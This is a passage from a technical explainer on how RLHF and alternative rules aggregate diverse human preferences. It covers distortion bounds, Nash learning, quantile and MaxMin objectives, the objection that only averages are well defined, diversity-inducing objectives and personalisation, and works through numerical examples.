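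$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

When nothing ties the learned policy to a reference policy, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of this expression and, for large β, at least about β. Nash learning from human feedback can achieve the lower limit. It looks for a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in an average vote.

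| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The loss grows with β because people who choose more reliably reveal less about how strongly they feel. Nash learning achieves the limit because its policy gets at least half the votes against the policy with the highest average reward. Straight lines bound the logistic curve from above and below, so getting at least half the votes guarantees a minimum average reward.

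A method with an optimal worst-case guarantee can still choose a poor compromise in a particular case. In the example of the three groups of readers, medium wins a slight majority against both other lengths, so Nash learning chooses it too. The best average reward is 1.33 times that of medium, well within the limit of about 2.1 for that population's β of 4. This ratio also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every reward would change 0.20 against 0.08, a factor of 2.5, to 1.20 against 1.08, a factor of about 1.1.

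### The exponential case and the reply

RLHF looks much worse when the learned policy has to stay close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. For example, suppose β is 10 and almost everyone gives response C a reward of 1, A a reward of 0.1 and B a reward of 0, but one user in 5,000 likes only B. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because of its few supporters. The learner ranks B above A if the votes almost always involve C, which here means sampling C over 21,000 times as often as A or B.

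This error would not matter if the system could produce C. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces C, and the limit on how far the system can depart from that policy effectively leaves only A and B to choose from. RLHF then picks B, which has an average reward of 0.0002, over A, which has an average reward of about 0.1. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee in this setting, whatever the reference policy is.

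*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". It attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy produces. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between these two distributions of responses. In a representative range of settings, RLHF has a distortion of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, if it clips (truncates) the learned rewards before optimising the policy. Because B is a logarithm, even a thousandfold ratio gives a B of only about 7.

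With no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This holds when the developer draws both responses in every comparison independently from the reference policy, β is at least 1, and the number of comparisons is unlimited (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*).

The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open. A developer who collects votes on the model's own responses comes close to the favourable conditions, while one who reuses votes on other models' responses may not. "Decent" refers to the average reward in the worst case. With β = 10, a system could deliver a fifth of the achievable average and still meet the best guarantee available. A guarantee about the average also doesn't protect any particular group.

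### What different rules choose for the same readers

A developer who knows the whole distribution can pursue aims other than the highest average. For the three groups of readers, the rules choose as follows:

| Rule | What it looks for | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Highest mean across readers | Short or long |
| Borda count | Most votes against a random alternative | Medium |
| 10% quantile | Highest reward that 90% of readers reach | Medium |
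| Worst-off group | Highest minimum across groups | Medium |
| Best of two samples | Highest average when each reader uses the better of two random responses | Short and long, half each |
| Asking | Each reader's own favourite | All three lengths |

Medium summaries leave nobody with a reward of 0 but do not give the highest average reward, so whether they are the right choice depends on the aim. The objection to the Bradley-Terry learner is that it chose them without anyone deciding that the aim was to leave nobody with 0. The grant example shows that the learner does not protect the worst-off in general.

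Ranking responses by a low quantile made harmful ones less attractive in Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test. This method suits cases where one serious objection should count heavily, but it is crude for matters of taste. A 10% quantile is affected by the views of a group that makes up 20% of users but not by those of a group that makes up 5%.

Low quantiles also depend strongly on the assumed shape of the distribution. If half of users give a response a reward of +3 and half give it −3, the fitted normal has a 1% quantile of about −7, although nobody's reward is below −3. If 2% of users give it −20 and the rest give it 1, the fitted normal's 1% quantile is about −6, while the true one is −20. Fitting a normal can therefore make a rule based on low quantiles too cautious about an ordinary disagreement and not cautious enough about a severe harm to a few people.

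*MaxMin-RLHF* protects groups explicitly by learning a reward for each one and training the system to maximise the lowest reward. This prevents a majority from ignoring a minority, but it gives a very small group as much influence as a large one. If the fitting procedure produces a group that does not exist, that group can also determine the outcome.

### The objection that only averages are well defined

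Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection to protecting the worst-off group. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes no votes, but it can change which group is worst off. If we subtract 5 from every reward of the readers who want long summaries, their rewards become −5, −4 and −1. These readers now have the lowest reward whatever the system does, so the rule switches from medium to long summaries.

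Under mild conditions, only an affine rule for combining groups' rewards, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. Under such a rule, adding a constant to one group's rewards shifts all responses by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This theorem excludes both the worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards and is unrelated to Nash learning. In an example from the survey by Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone 2 and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare ranks the first higher because 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1.

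The objection is sound for systems that learn one policy from comparisons alone. It does not apply if the developer has information that fixes a zero point for each group, such as ratings of what counts as acceptable. A developer could also set each group's reward for the current system to zero and maximise the smallest improvement any group receives. Doing so is a moral choice about what people are entitled to, which cannot be settled with data.

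The theorem does not require equal weights. A weighted average that gives low-income students more influence is equally well defined. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights as the natural default, but they call the choice "inherently a social and policy question" and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Offering variety or asking

A system that can give different responses does not have to settle on one compromise. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single reward with a distribution ρ over reward functions. Their method draws n responses from the policy and a reward function R from ρ, and counts only the best response:

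$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_i R(y_i)\Big]$$

With n = 1, this is the ordinary average, and a policy that always gives the same response can be optimal. When n is 2 or more, variety helps because a second response can please someone the first did not. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if the reward functions are equally likely and each accepts one distinct response, the best policy produces all of those responses equally often.

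For groups of unequal size, the result depends on n. Suppose a share w of users accepts only A and the rest accept only B. If the policy produces A with probability p, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

At n = 2, responses are split in exactly the same proportions as users, so if users are split 90/10, responses are too. At n = 3, the response preferred by that 10% minority appears 25% of the time.

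When each user sees only one response, varying responses in proportion to group size satisfies fewer users than always giving the majority's response. With a 90/10 split, varying them satisfies 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of users, while always giving the majority's response satisfies 90%. Showing alternatives side by side avoids this loss. For the two groups with different ideals of formality, a single response at −2 or 2 satisfies 48% of users, two independent random draws from these levels satisfy 72%, and offering one of each satisfies 95%.

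A system that asks users what they prefer can do as well with a single response. Brodkey and colleagues give a simple example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type gets a reward of 1 from the response it prefers and 0 from the other, and the two types prefer different responses. Any policy that treats everyone alike averages ½, while a policy that knows each user's type averages 1. In the example with three groups of readers, learning which length each reader prefers raises the average from 1.33 to 3.

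A question helps less if the system interprets the answer with the wrong distribution. Suppose the assistant asks whether a user's ideal formality is above or below 0, and the user says above. The fitted normal distribution is densest just above 0 for these users, so with a tolerance of 1, a level of 1 appears best and is predicted to satisfy 67% of them. It actually satisfies only 50%. A developer who knew about the two groups would choose 2 and satisfy 95%.

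Systems can sometimes use what they already know about a user instead of asking. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that learns different response probabilities for overlapping groups, and tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, and defined groups by characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. They measured each group's distortion against the best single policy for that group. The highest group distortion averaged 1.08 for their method and 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population.

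An untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often scored 1.12, better than Nash learning. Training on everyone's votes raised average satisfaction but made some groups worse off. The researchers chose the groups partly from a reserved sample of the ratings, so less informative groups might bring smaller gains.

Personalisation is not always possible or desirable. A system may not know who its user is. Shirali and colleagues argue that a shared standard can matter more than individual taste when a question concerns truth or safety. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring responses to each person can narrow what they read and reinforce what they already believe.
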